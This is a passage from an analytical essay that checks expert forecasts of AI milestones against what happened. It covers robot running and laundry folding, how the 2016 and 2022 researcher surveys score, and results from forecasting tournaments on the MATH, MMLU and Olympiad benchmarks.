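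On 19 April 2026 Lightning, a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor that navigated on its own, won the next race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human world record for the half-marathon, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the month before, was 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Another Honor robot finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, according to WYSU's *A humanoid robot sprints past the human half-marathon world record* (2026), but a person was steering it by remote control. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) says the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. This gave the faster robot an official time of about 58 minutes, which put it behind Lightning.

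Nobody seems to have held the 5 km race that the survey described, but the half-marathon times allow a comparison. At their average speeds over 21 km, Lightning would cover 5 km in 11 minutes and 57 seconds, and the remote-controlled robot in 11 minutes and 27 seconds. Both times are faster than the men's world record for 5 km on the road, which is 12 minutes and 49 seconds.

The conditions differed somewhat from those of a human race. The robots ran on a separate track beside the human runners and started one at a time, 30 seconds apart. Teams could also lift a fallen robot off the ground (BGR, *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record*, 2026). Lightning hit a railing a few metres from the finish and needed help to get up (Jacobs, *Humanoid robots race past humans to set Beijing half-marathon record*, 2026). Such help could lead to disqualification in a human race.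 But the crash came 16 km after the 5 km point, and a 12-minute race should not require a battery change.

The evidence for this milestone is better than for most robot demonstrations. The organisers used timing chips and sensor mats along the course, and a judge in a golf cart followed each robot. The course included slopes, curves and narrow sections. The organisers weren't neutral, because they were promoting the local robotics industry, but the result would be hard to fake in front of thousands of runners and spectators.

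At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August, Tiangong Ultra ran 1,500 metres in 2 minutes 21.6 seconds, more than a minute faster than the human record. The best robot time at the previous year's games was 6 minutes 34.4 seconds, according to Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026).

The winning machines were highly specialised, though. In Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026), Scott Walter, who researches robotics companies for an investment fund, called them "barely humanoid". Their builders had removed hands, wrists and many joints to save weight. Walter said the robots could neither stop without crashing nor take the curve to slow down. Such robots could not race through city streets, but Lightning had already done so in April, and the survey's milestone required two legs but not hands.

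The milestone therefore arrived in April 2026, just under two years before the combined median forecast. Respondents who named years gave a median forecast of ten years, or mid-2026, which was within about two months of the actual date.

### Laundry and LEGO

The laundry milestone requires a robot to fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Speed is the difficult part, because a shop worker can fold a T-shirt in seconds. Alexander labels the milestone as folding as well as the best humans, which is much harder.

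Researchers at Berkeley published the first well-known results on robotic laundry folding in 2010, when their robot needed more than 20 minutes to fold a towel. In 2022 a team from Berkeley and Karlsruhe presented SpeedFolding, a two-armed system that smoothed and folded a crumpled garment every 90 to 120 seconds in the team's own timed tests. It was much faster than the 2010 robot but still far slower than a person.

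The demonstrations since then have come mainly from companies. In October 2024 the start-up Physical Intelligence released videos of a robot that took clothes out of a dryer and folded them on a table. In August 2025 Figure released a video of a humanoid folding towels. Such videos show that a robot completed the task at least once, but not how often it failed or how it would cope with clothes that the company didn't choose. The footage may also be sped up.

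Dyna Robotics gave more useful figures in 2025, reporting that its robot had folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a success rate above 99 per cent and at about 60 per cent of human speed. These are the company's own figures, and napkins are the easiest kind of laundry to fold because they are flat, identical squares. Still, a robot that works at that speed is not hopelessly far from the goal. No company seems to have since published a timed comparison showing that its robot matches shop staff on ordinary clothes.

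The LEGO item requires a robot to build any set from the pieces and the instructions, without specialised hardware. In 2025 researchers at Carnegie Mellon had two robot arms build LEGO models together, but the arms held a tool designed for the bricks, so they did not meet the hardware condition. Later that year the start-up Generalist released a video of a robot with ordinary grippers copying structures that a person had just built from a few bricks. A large set can contain thousands of pieces, including gears, axles and stickers, and the robot would have to build it from a thick booklet of drawings.

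The word "any" in "any LEGO set" makes the milestone very demanding, since a robot that could build 95 per cent of all sets would still fail. A scorer who relaxed the wording to "most ordinary sets" might count it as reached several years sooner. As of December 2026, two years after the median forecast date, no robot seems to have met either version in public.

### Truck driving

Besides the 32 milestones, Grace and colleagues asked survey respondents when machines could take over particular jobs. The combined forecast for truck drivers was 2027. Respondents with first degrees from Asia and North America roughly agreed on that date, but those with first degrees from Europe expected it in 13.2 years, or 2029.

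A job counted as automated once someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. The forecast for truck driving would therefore come true if one company could operate a driverless truck that met both conditions, even if regulators kept it off the roads. A company could also run a hundred driverless trucks at a loss without fulfilling the forecast.

Demonstrations of driverless trucks began early. In 2019 Starsky Robotics sent a truck about nine miles along a Florida highway with nobody on board, but the company closed the following year. Waymo, the leading operator of driverless taxis, stopped most of its work on trucks in 2023. In the spring of 2025 Aurora began regular deliveries between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though it said the system still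 did all the driving.

These services show that a computer can drive a loaded truck on chosen highways. A truck driver's job also includes handling snow, roadworks, tight loading bays and breakdowns, and securing the load. No company has publicly shown that a machine can do all of this more cheaply than a person. The forecast has up to a year left to run, so its signed error can't be calculated yet, but a machine that does the whole job by the end of 2027 would be a surprise.

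### Too hard, or not worth the trouble?

Five of the ten milestones are open and past their median dates: Angry Birds, StarCraft, the 20-minute Atari test, laundry and LEGO. All except LEGO have also passed the date by which the respondents who named years thought success was 90 per cent likely. That date was mid-2022 for Angry Birds and mid-2026 for the other three. In 2023 Levermore found that progress in games and robotics was slower than the experts expected, while progress in text and code was faster.

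Laundry and LEGO, which both depend on hands, may be late because researchers underestimated how hard it is to act in the physical world. That can't explain the three late games, which need no robot, and it doesn't fit running, which came slightly early. Walter said that movement on legs was "mostly solved" and called handling objects the greatest remaining challenge. A running robot repeats nearly the same motion thousands of times, and developers can rehearse it in a simulator, whereas a shirt crumples differently every time and cloth is hard to simulate. Even the sprinting robots had trouble once they had to hold something. Only one team completed the 4 × 100 metre relay at the August games, in 4 minutes and 11 seconds, and one of its members told Global Times that the baton exchange was among the biggest challenges.

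The late games fit better with the explanation that the richest laboratories had no reason to finish them. DeepMind already had publicity and a *Nature* paper once AlphaStar reached the top 0.2 per cent of players. Learning from video and overtaking the last few professionals would have been expensive and impressed few people outside the field. OpenAI also retired its program for the video game Dota 2 after it beat the world champions in April 2019. Within a few years both companies were putting most of their effort into language models, which they could sell.

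Angry Birds never had much prestige as a milestone. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (2018) described video-game contests as extremely popular, but this one attracted mainly students and small university groups. Their programs failed for years to beat the best human players, which is some evidence that the problem is hard but a poor guide to what a large laboratory could do. Small teams had also failed to improve on a four-stone handicap in Go for three years before DeepMind announced AlphaGo.

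The forecasts were about feasibility, so it matters what a large laboratory could have done. If DeepMind could have beaten the best Angry Birds players in 2019 by assigning twenty people to the problem, the forecast was exactly right rather than more than seven years too early. Nobody can rule this out without making the attempt, though it is just as possible that they would have failed.

Robot running shows how quickly a milestone can be reached once people put money and effort into it. The number of teams in the Beijing half-marathon rose from about 20 in 2025 to more than 100 in 2026, and the winning time fell by more than two-thirds. GlobeNewswire's *Running to the future, China's robo-athletes showcase industrial capability* (2026) described the race as a way to draw capital, talent and engineers to problems that the market doesn't yet pay anyone to solve. The founder of a robot-joint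 company gave joint cooling as an example, and Honor's engineers built a liquid-cooling system for Lightning. The release is promotional, and motors and control software were improving anyway, so the race can't explain all of the progress. But a scorer who blamed the slow times in 2025 on the difficulty of physical skills would have been wrong within a year.

Lack of interest explains the delay in laundry folding much less well than it explains the delays in StarCraft and Angry Birds. Investors have put billions of dollars into companies that build general-purpose robots, and those companies often show their robots folding clothes. A company whose robot folded as fast as a shop worker would have a strong reason to let outsiders time it. Of the five late milestones, laundry is therefore the one where the researchers were most clearly too optimistic. They may have been just as over-optimistic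 about StarCraft and Angry Birds, but the evidence doesn't show whether laboratories were unable to do those tasks or just didn't bother. LEGO falls in between, because few customers would pay for a robot that builds toys, but a robot that could build any set would be dexterous enough for a lot of paid work.

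## How the surveys scored overall, and what repeat surveys show

The 2016 researchers' forecasts varied widely in accuracy. Poker arrived within months of its forecast date, the Putnam milestone came 24 years early, and laundry folding is almost five years overdue. Levermore and Alexander each scored the forecasts as a whole in 2023, and both thought they had held up well. The forecasts look weaker now that ten years have passed, and the researchers who answered the same questions in 2022 did much worse than the 2016 group.

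### Two scorings in 2023

Levermore used only the answers of respondents who had named years, which gave him median dates for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of each milestone being feasible. From these he estimated the chance respondents had given each milestone of being feasible within five and a half years. When that point fell between two of the dates, as it usually did, he used the lower percentage. For example, respondents gave telephone banking a 10 per cent chance within three years and a 50 per cent chance within six. He scored this forecast as 10 per cent, though respondents presumably put the chance within five and a half years above 40 per cent.

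He judged that ten of the 32 milestones had been reached. The Brier score then works out as follows.

| Chance after rounding | Milestones | Reached | Not reached | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 18 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 22 | 6.80 |

His score is 6.80 divided by 32, or 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 per cent. Over 70 per cent of the 6.80 comes from six milestones that arrived after being given a rounded chance of only 10 per cent: showing a scene from a new angle, transcription, Python code, open-ended questions, questions with no definite answer, and explaining a machine's moves.

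The rounding rule makes the respondents look more cautious than they were. The rounded chances add up to 6.8 expected arrivals. When Levermore estimated the in-between chances by eye he got about nine, which is close to the ten that he thought had happened. (He was unsure about the ten as well, and thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15.)

He also believed that the rounding rule made the Brier score unfairly bad, but it seems to have made little difference. Drawing a straight line between each milestone's dates instead of rounding gives about nine expected arrivals and a score of 0.22. The six surprises then add slightly less to the score, while Angry Birds and telephone banking add more because respondents were more confident about them than the rounded figures suggest.

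To test whether the experts had the overall pace right, Levermore rescored their forecasts as if they had all expected slower or faster progress. Making every forecast 1.5 times longer worsened the score to 0.27 (0.26 in his summary), and making them 1.5 times shorter worsened it to 0.29. Smaller changes, by a factor of 1.2, gave 0.25 and 0.24. The real forecasts scored better than all four alternatives. They still do with straight lines instead of rounding, but the scores for the two larger changes are then only 0.23 and 0.25, and 32 milestones are too few to make much of differences that small.

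Levermore also shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would progress fastest. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

Someone who expected nine arrivals but gave every milestone the same 28 per cent chance would have scored 0.22, the same as the experts scored without rounding. The experts' views on individual milestones therefore did almost nothing to improve their score.

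Respondents mainly misjudged how quickly text and code would advance relative to games and robotics. Text and code ran ahead of the forecasts, while games and robotics fell behind. With straight lines again, the forecasts work out to about five arrivals among the 21 non-game items that need only a computer, and Levermore counted eight. For the eleven game and robot items, they work out to about four, and he counted two.

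Alexander compared dates instead of probabilities. He found that six milestones came earlier than their median dates and six were late, and he saw no consistent bias towards optimism or pessimism. The six late ones appear to be translation, telephone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari test and laundry, none of which had arrived. Five other milestones had arrived within about a year of their median dates.

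The balance between early and late depends partly on when he checked. All six early milestones had a median date of 2026, so in 2023 they could only be early or not yet due. The late ones all had median dates of 2023 or earlier. Of the eleven milestones due by the end of 2023, about half had arrived, as we would expect if the medians were sound. But most of those that hadn't arrived involved games and robots, while nearly all the early arrivals among the other 21 involved language and code.

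Alexander was also impressed that only Angry Birds had fallen outside the experts' stated range. He called this range a 90 per cent interval, but it runs from the 10 per cent date to the 90 per cent date, so it should contain about eight outcomes in ten. The test meant little in 2023, because a milestone can't count as late until its 90 per cent date has passed. Only three of those dates had passed, for poker, Angry Birds and grouping unseen objects, so a single miss was not an impressive record.

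### The count after ten years

The combined forecasts put 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years of the survey, or by mid-2026. How many arrived depends on how strictly the wording is read. The strict count below includes only milestones with a reasonably clear case for a public demonstration. The lenient count adds five disputed milestones (sorting, Python code, all Atari games, explaining moves and a Top 40 song), translation, and two tasks that current systems seem to do well but that nobody has properly compared with people (recognising an object from one picture and reading aloud).

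| Milestones | Number | Arrived by mid-2026, strict | Arrived by mid-2026, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by mid-2026: language, images, sound and code | 13 | 6 | 11 |
| Expected by mid-2026: games and robots | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected later | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 18 |

Between 7 and 13 of the 20 expected milestones arrived in time. The forecasts gave each of the 20 a better than even chance of arriving by mid-2026, and some had been due for years, so somewhat more than ten should have arrived if the forecasts were sound. Thirteen fits this well, but seven is clearly too few. Three of the twelve milestones expected later had also arrived: the new camera angle, the Putnam competition and the 5 km race. The lenient reading adds two more, explaining moves and a Top 40 song. Extending the count to December 2026 would add publishable mathematics to the lenient total.

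The respondents who named years gave chances that add up to between 18 and 19 of the 32 milestones arriving within ten years. The lenient count of 18 is very close to this, while the strict count is little more than half of it. These respondents put 28 milestones within ten years, but fifteen of those were at exactly ten years, which means they gave each of the fifteen only an even chance of arriving by then. Treating all 28 as firm predictions would make the respondents look far too optimistic on either count.

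Their forecasts for particular milestones have been overconfident, though. By mid-2026, nine milestones had passed the dates by which they were given a 90 per cent chance of arriving, so about eight should have arrived. Five had not (telephone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari test and laundry), and sorting is disputed. Two others arrived before their 10 per cent dates: the Putnam competition, which was given only a 10 per cent chance by 2031, and all Atari games, if Agent57 counts.

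These misses raise the Brier score sharply. With the same rounding as in 2023, the forecasts for mid-2026 score 0.30 on the lenient reading and 0.33 on the strict one. Both are worse than always forecasting 50 per cent, and 0.33 is what random guesses would score. Nineteen of the forecasts are now exactly 50 per cent and score 0.25 each whatever happened, so the result depends on the other thirteen.

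These scores are not a final verdict on the experts, for two reasons. First, the respondents who named probabilities gave six of the nine supposedly near-certain milestones only a 40 to 70 per cent chance by 2026, so their misses on those were less serious. Second, the forecasts were about feasibility, and a milestone may have been feasible even if nobody attempted it. If one of the large laboratories could have beaten people at Angry Birds and StarCraft and passed the Atari test, but none tried, the lenient score improves to 0.23. Telephone banking and laundry would still count against the experts, because companies had good commercial reasons to attempt both.

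### The same questions in 2019 and 2022

A single survey can't show whether its respondents had a good method or happened to be asked at a good time. Asking the same questions again gives some evidence, because forecasters have little reason to change their predicted dates unless they learn something new.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a survey sent in late 2019 to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. The researchers received 84 replies and could match 49 of them with the same person's earlier answers. The group's date for HLMI moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, in little more than three years, although with so few people the change could be due to chance.

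They also surveyed new people, 296 of whom gave usable forecasts. The 2019 respondents expected several narrow milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had, including assembling any LEGO set and composing a Top 40 song. The forecast for writing a *New York Times* best-seller moved from 2059 to 2034, the largest change that Zhang and colleagues highlighted. They suggested that recent progress in language models might explain it.

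Some of that change may come from how Zhang and colleagues combined the answers. Grace and colleagues originally estimated 2049 for the best-seller, and the median of the respondents who named years was 2046, but Zhang and colleagues give 2059 for the same survey. This is probably because the 2016 organisers averaged everyone's curves, while Zhang and colleagues took the medians of the numbers that define the curves' shape and scale, then drew one curve from those two medians. Depending on the method, the estimated date for the best-seller therefore moved 12 to 25 years earlier.

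The forum post *2022 ai expert survey results* warned that the 2019 team had also altered many questions, so much of its data can't be compared directly with the other surveys. A member of the team replied that the people from 2016 had received exactly the same questions as before, including the milestones. But if each of those 49 people answered questions about four milestones again, only about six people answered for each milestone, which is too few to show a trend.

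In a much larger repeat between June and August 2022, Grace put the 2016 questions to a new group of authors from the same two conferences, and 738 responded. Only 45 of them had taken part before, so the comparison is mostly between two samples of the same profession, not between the same people's opinions over time.

Alexander scored these forecasts about a year later and found that nine milestones had arrived earlier than expected and none on time or late. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving so early. The table compares some of the 2016 and 2022 forecasts, using the medians he listed.

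| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group unseen objects | 2020 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021, disputed |
| Answer factoid questions | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| High-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
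| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | open |
| 5 km race | 2026 | 2032 | 2026 |
| Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Publishable mathematics | 2066 | 2037 | 2026, disputed |

The score of nine milestones early and none late makes the forecasts look worse than it should, because no milestone could have been late yet. Alexander was writing in 2023, and the earliest date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds. That milestone has since become late, as has StarCraft, which respondents expected in 2025.

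Even so, far more milestones arrived early than late. Alexander left out transcription and the new camera angle, both of which he had counted as reached when he scored the 2016 survey. The Putnam competition and 5 km race milestones have been reached since he wrote. If all four are included, thirteen milestones came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and two are late. Three of the thirteen are disputed, and dropping them would leave ten.

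Respondents gave future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached. These were still in the survey because Grace kept all the old questions so that the two surveys could be compared. Respondents expected a program to reach World Series level at poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus did. They also expected AI to write Python code and group unseen objects in 2025, although Alexander dates both to 2021.

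Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a finished task, and so looked for a harder reading of the question. Alexander tested this explanation with five milestones that he credits to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed, so these tasks were still unfinished when respondents answered. Respondents expected them to take 4, 5, 5, 9 and 10 years, similar to their forecasts for other hard problems.

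His test is good, but the verdicts on two of the five tasks, sorting long lists and explaining a machine's moves, are disputed. The respondents were clearly too pessimistic about the other three, which are all kinds of question-answering. Many of them may not have heard of Pluribus when they made their poker forecasts. As Alexander pointed out, many of these experts had worked on something like a vision program or a robot arm, and may never have thought about the other tasks in the survey.

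The experts also predicted the order of the milestones poorly. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. As in 2016, they expected the Angry Birds milestone to come first.

In mathematics, however, the 2022 respondents did far better than the earlier group. Their forecast for the Putnam competition was 2027 rather than 2051, within about two years of the actual date, and their forecast for publishable mathematics was 29 years earlier than the previous one. They had evidently noticed some of the progress since 2016, but not in the tasks where it would soon be most visible.

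### Always the same distance away

One explanation is that researchers pick a set number of years ahead instead of estimating a particular date. Alexander cites Charles Platt's observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about thirty years away. Thirty years is near enough to interest listeners, but far enough away that nobody will ask how it will be achieved, and forecasters have usually retired by the time anyone can check.

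For narrow milestones the distances would be shorter. Alexander thinks that in both surveys respondents placed easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and hard ones about fifty years away. If people say "six years" about a problem that seems difficult but not hopeless, they will answer 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the milestone then arrives in 2023, the first group is off by one year and the second by five, although both answered the same way.

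The forecasts partly fit this pattern. The median change between the surveys was three years later. It would have been zero if respondents had kept the same dates, and six years if they had kept each milestone the same number of years away. Of the 32 dates, 27 moved later, seven of them by six years or more. The average change was only about one year, because the dates for the two mathematics milestones and the best-seller moved much earlier.

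Some of this slipping is reasonable, though. Suppose someone in 2016 gave the answers that were typical for many milestones: a 10 per cent chance of arrival within five years, 50 per cent within ten and 90 per cent within fifteen. If six years pass without the milestone arriving, and there is no other news, about 18 per cent of the original probability is ruled out. Half of the remaining 82 per cent falls within just over eleven years of 2016, so the median should move about one year later. Eight milestones moved by exactly one year.

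Someone who sees the same chance of a breakthrough every year should always put the median forecast the same number of years away. If that chance is a little under 7 per cent, the median is ten years away in 2016 and, if nothing has happened, still ten years away in 2022. Forecasts for milestones that were overdue by 2022, such as Angry Birds, had to move later in any case. The median slip of three years is therefore weak evidence that researchers were repeating the same number of years out of habit.

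The individual cases are better evidence. The forecast date for poker slipped by eight years even though AI had already reached that milestone, and no consistent way of updating a forecast can produce that. The date for answering questions with no definite answer slipped by the full six years, from 2026 to 2032, while language models were improving quickly. Someone who had expected that milestone in 2026 and followed the field should have kept the date or moved it earlier.

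If habit explains many of the answers, the accuracy of the 2016 survey was partly luck. A burst of milestones arrived between 2021 and early 2023, five to seven years after the survey, and that is roughly how far away people place moderately hard problems whatever year they are asked. If ChatGPT and similar models had appeared in 2018 or 2030, the same answers would have looked poor. The 2016 group's Brier score fits this explanation, because it was no better than the score of someone who knew the overall pace of progress but had no view on individual milestones. Habit doesn't explain why poker and the history essay arrived almost exactly on their forecast dates, but a few close hits among 32 forecasts are likely by chance.

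Researchers' sense of how fast the field was moving may also have affected their forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares how respondents in 2016 and 2022 answered when asked whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in their area. In 2016, 67 per cent chose the second half, meaning that progress had sped up, and 10 per cent chose the first. In 2022, only a few months before ChatGPT's release, the shares were 56 and 18 per cent.

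### After ChatGPT

Grace's team ran the survey again in October 2023, after ChatGPT had made the progress in language obvious. They invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 people responded, or 15 per cent of those they reached. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that they first tested the invitation on two groups of about a thousand people, one with payment and one without, and then decided to offer everyone $50. Each milestone received around 250 forecasts, compared with 44 in 2016, so the results depend much less on who happened to answer each question.

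This time, the predicted dates moved earlier than in 2022 for 21 of the 32 milestones in both surveys and later for 11. On average, they moved one year earlier. Since about fifteen months had passed between the surveys, the average predicted wait shrank by more than two years. If respondents had kept predicting the same wait, their dates would have moved more than a year later.

The average shift was still a small correction for people who had just seen so many of the old forecasts fail. The questionnaire again included all the 2016 milestones, whether or not anyone had reached them. A 2027 forecast for poker, for example, needed to move eight years earlier to be right, but the average shift would have brought it only to 2026. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 of the tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier, even though the new respondents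 had seen ChatGPT.

The 2023 survey added seven tasks, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without help. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of doing each of these two by 2028. They put 33 of the survey's 39 tasks within ten years, compared with 20 of 32 in 2016. The increase could mean that researchers had become more optimistic, or that they tend to put anything that seems possible ten years away.

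Forecasts of general AI moved much further. The median date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the fourth survey. The organisers ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio.hu, they sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people they had invited by mistake. Portfolio.hu's article covers the results on general AI and its risks, and gives no new dates for the narrow milestones.

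Portfolio.hu also reports that the organisers think the sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues used to find names. This problem probably affects forecasts of every kind. In 2016 a list of conference authors was a good way to find the people building the most advanced systems. By 2022 some of the people who could best have predicted ChatGPT were working on it, and a survey of published authors can draw on less of this work as companies keep more of it private.

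## Forecasting tournaments and short-range forecasts

Respondents to the researcher surveys spent a few seconds on each number, and scorers later had to argue about what the milestones meant. Forecasting tournaments largely avoid both problems. The organisers name a test and a deadline, reward accuracy, and publish the results even when the forecasts were poor. Many deadlines are set only one to four years ahead, so a fair number have already passed.

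Tournament forecasters usually predict how high a score will be on a certain date, not when a milestone will arrive. Comparing their forecasts with the actual scores still shows whether progress came early or late. If they expect a score of 50 per cent by June and the best system scores 60 that month, it must have passed 50 before June.

### Extending the trend in Atari scores

Brundage, who had estimated AlphaGo's strength before the Lee Sedol match, also made some of the first scored forecasts of AI benchmarks. In spring 2016 he plotted the median score of the best programs across several dozen Atari games, on a scale where 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is a professional game tester's performance. He extended the trend with a straight line and an exponential curve, and forecast a median of 190 to 250 per cent by the end of the year.

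In January 2017 Brundage judged his forecast about right, because two new DeepMind papers had scores near the bottom and top of his range. But a year later, in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) put the best score of 2016 at about 150 per cent, or 250 per cent with settings tuned separately for each game. Without that tuning, his forecast was too high.

For 2017 he published a list of forecasts with probabilities, and eleven of them could be scored at the end of the year. Seven came true:

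- three about Atari scores, including an 80 per cent chance that the best median would be between 300 and 500 per cent;
- one about programs learning Atari games from less play;
- one about superhuman scores in DeepMind's Labyrinth mazes;
- one that no human would defeat AlphaGo;
- one that nobody would build human-level AI.

The other four forecasts were too optimistic. He had given a 70 per cent chance each to superhuman play at Montezuma's Revenge and to an impressive result in transfer learning, which means using skills from one task in another. He had given 60 per cent each to speech recognition being essentially solved and to a deep-learning program finishing in the top three of a StarCraft contest, where the best such program came fourth.

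His Brier score was 0.22, a little better than the 0.25 from always saying 50 per cent. His calculation includes a twelfth forecast that he had marked as not applicable, and without it the score improves to 0.21. He also had the overall pace about right, since his eleven probabilities add up to 7.75 and seven of the events happened.

The result depends heavily on how much computing power a program may use. A system called Ape-X reached a median of 434 per cent in 2017, but it used far more computing power than earlier programs. The best score with resources like those of 2016 was 223 per cent. Marc Bellemare, an Atari expert who helped with the scoring, thought all three Atari score forecasts would have failed if programs had to use the same amount of computing power. Brundage's Brier score would then have been 0.30.

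All four incorrect forecasts overestimated progress, partly because of how Brundage phrased them. A forecast that programs will be "superhuman" by December can fail only if progress is too slow. Brundage recognised this but still concluded that he had relied too much on a few optimistic experts and on how fashionable a research area was. The forecasts he based on measured trends did better.

At least one of the failed forecasts missed by only ten months. In October 2018, OpenAI published a program that passed his mark on Montezuma's Revenge. He had also given even odds that a machine would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. AlphaStar did so that December, but DeepMind did not announce it until 24 January 2019. He was right by the date of the match, but the milestone came a few weeks late if dated by its first public demonstration.

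### The mathematics benchmark that jumped in a day

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. Forecasters predicted the best score as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The two best-known were MATH, a set of competition problems that require a worked-out answer, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level.

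When the contest began, the best system scored 6.9 per cent on MATH. Forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7 per cent by June 2022, but it reached 50.3 per cent. On MMLU they expected 57.1 per cent, and the result was about 68 per cent. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that both results lay in the far tail of the forecasters' probability distributions. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to reach 52 per cent until 2025, so progress on that benchmark was about three years ahead of their forecast.

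The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematical text, which Google released on the day of the deadline. The previous best score was about 7 per cent. If Google had waited until 1 July, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have looked slightly optimistic. Such jumps make any single deadline a poor test. But the forecasters had put very little probability on a jump of this size, and the following years confirmed that they had been too cautious.

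The platform's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may explain some of the overconfidence but can't explain all of it. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

Steinhardt admitted that he would have done worse. In 2021 he was surprised that forecasters expected accuracy on MATH to pass 50 per cent even by 2025. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) reproduces a statement in which his student Alexander Wei recalled forecasting 30 per cent by July 2025 and thinking everyone else was too optimistic. In July 2025 Wei announced OpenAI's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

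In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of the best scores on MATH and MMLU in June 2023. He slightly overestimated the MATH score, which was 69.6 per cent (the 41st percentile of his distribution), and underestimated the MMLU score, which was 86.4 per cent (the 66th percentile). The combined forecast on Metaculus was similar and did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters again put MMLU far too low.

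Steinhardt had also written down where he expected the gains on MATH to come from, such as larger models and better prompts for step-by-step reasoning. He could easily imagine a gain of 14 points from these sources, and accuracy rose by about 18 points. He concluded in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) that most of his reasoning had held up, though he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data as well. Sound reasoning is better evidence of skill than a correct number alone, because a forecast can get the date right and the method wrong, as Hsu's did for Go.

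### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate probability forecasts who usually have no special knowledge of the subject. They forecast both long-term dangers and outcomes that would be known within a few years. The organisers scored the first 38 of 172 questions in 2025 and published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

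Four of those questions were about AI achievements. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome, as listed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
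| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the three benchmarks, these figures are presumably the probability each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If a group's forecasts are sound, that probability should average about 50 per cent over many questions, because results should fall above the median as often as below it. Over these three, the experts averaged 30 per cent and the superforecasters 12 per cent. Both groups therefore expected lower scores than the models achieved, and the superforecasters were further off. The three results are not independent, though, because the same improvements in language models raised all three scores.

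Steinhardt had noticed two years earlier that the superforecasters' predictions for MATH were too low. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave a 95 per cent chance that the best score in 2024 would be below 55 per cent, although Minerva had already scored 50 per cent. They later raised their forecasts. Some may not have heard about Minerva's result, and the experts may have done better mainly because they had.

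Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but neither individual nor median forecasts beat simply extending the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This result is therefore weaker support for trend forecasts in AI than it seems.

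### Olympiad gold

In early 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, looked for an event on which their forecasts differed. They chose an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance below 8 per cent and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as above 16 per cent.

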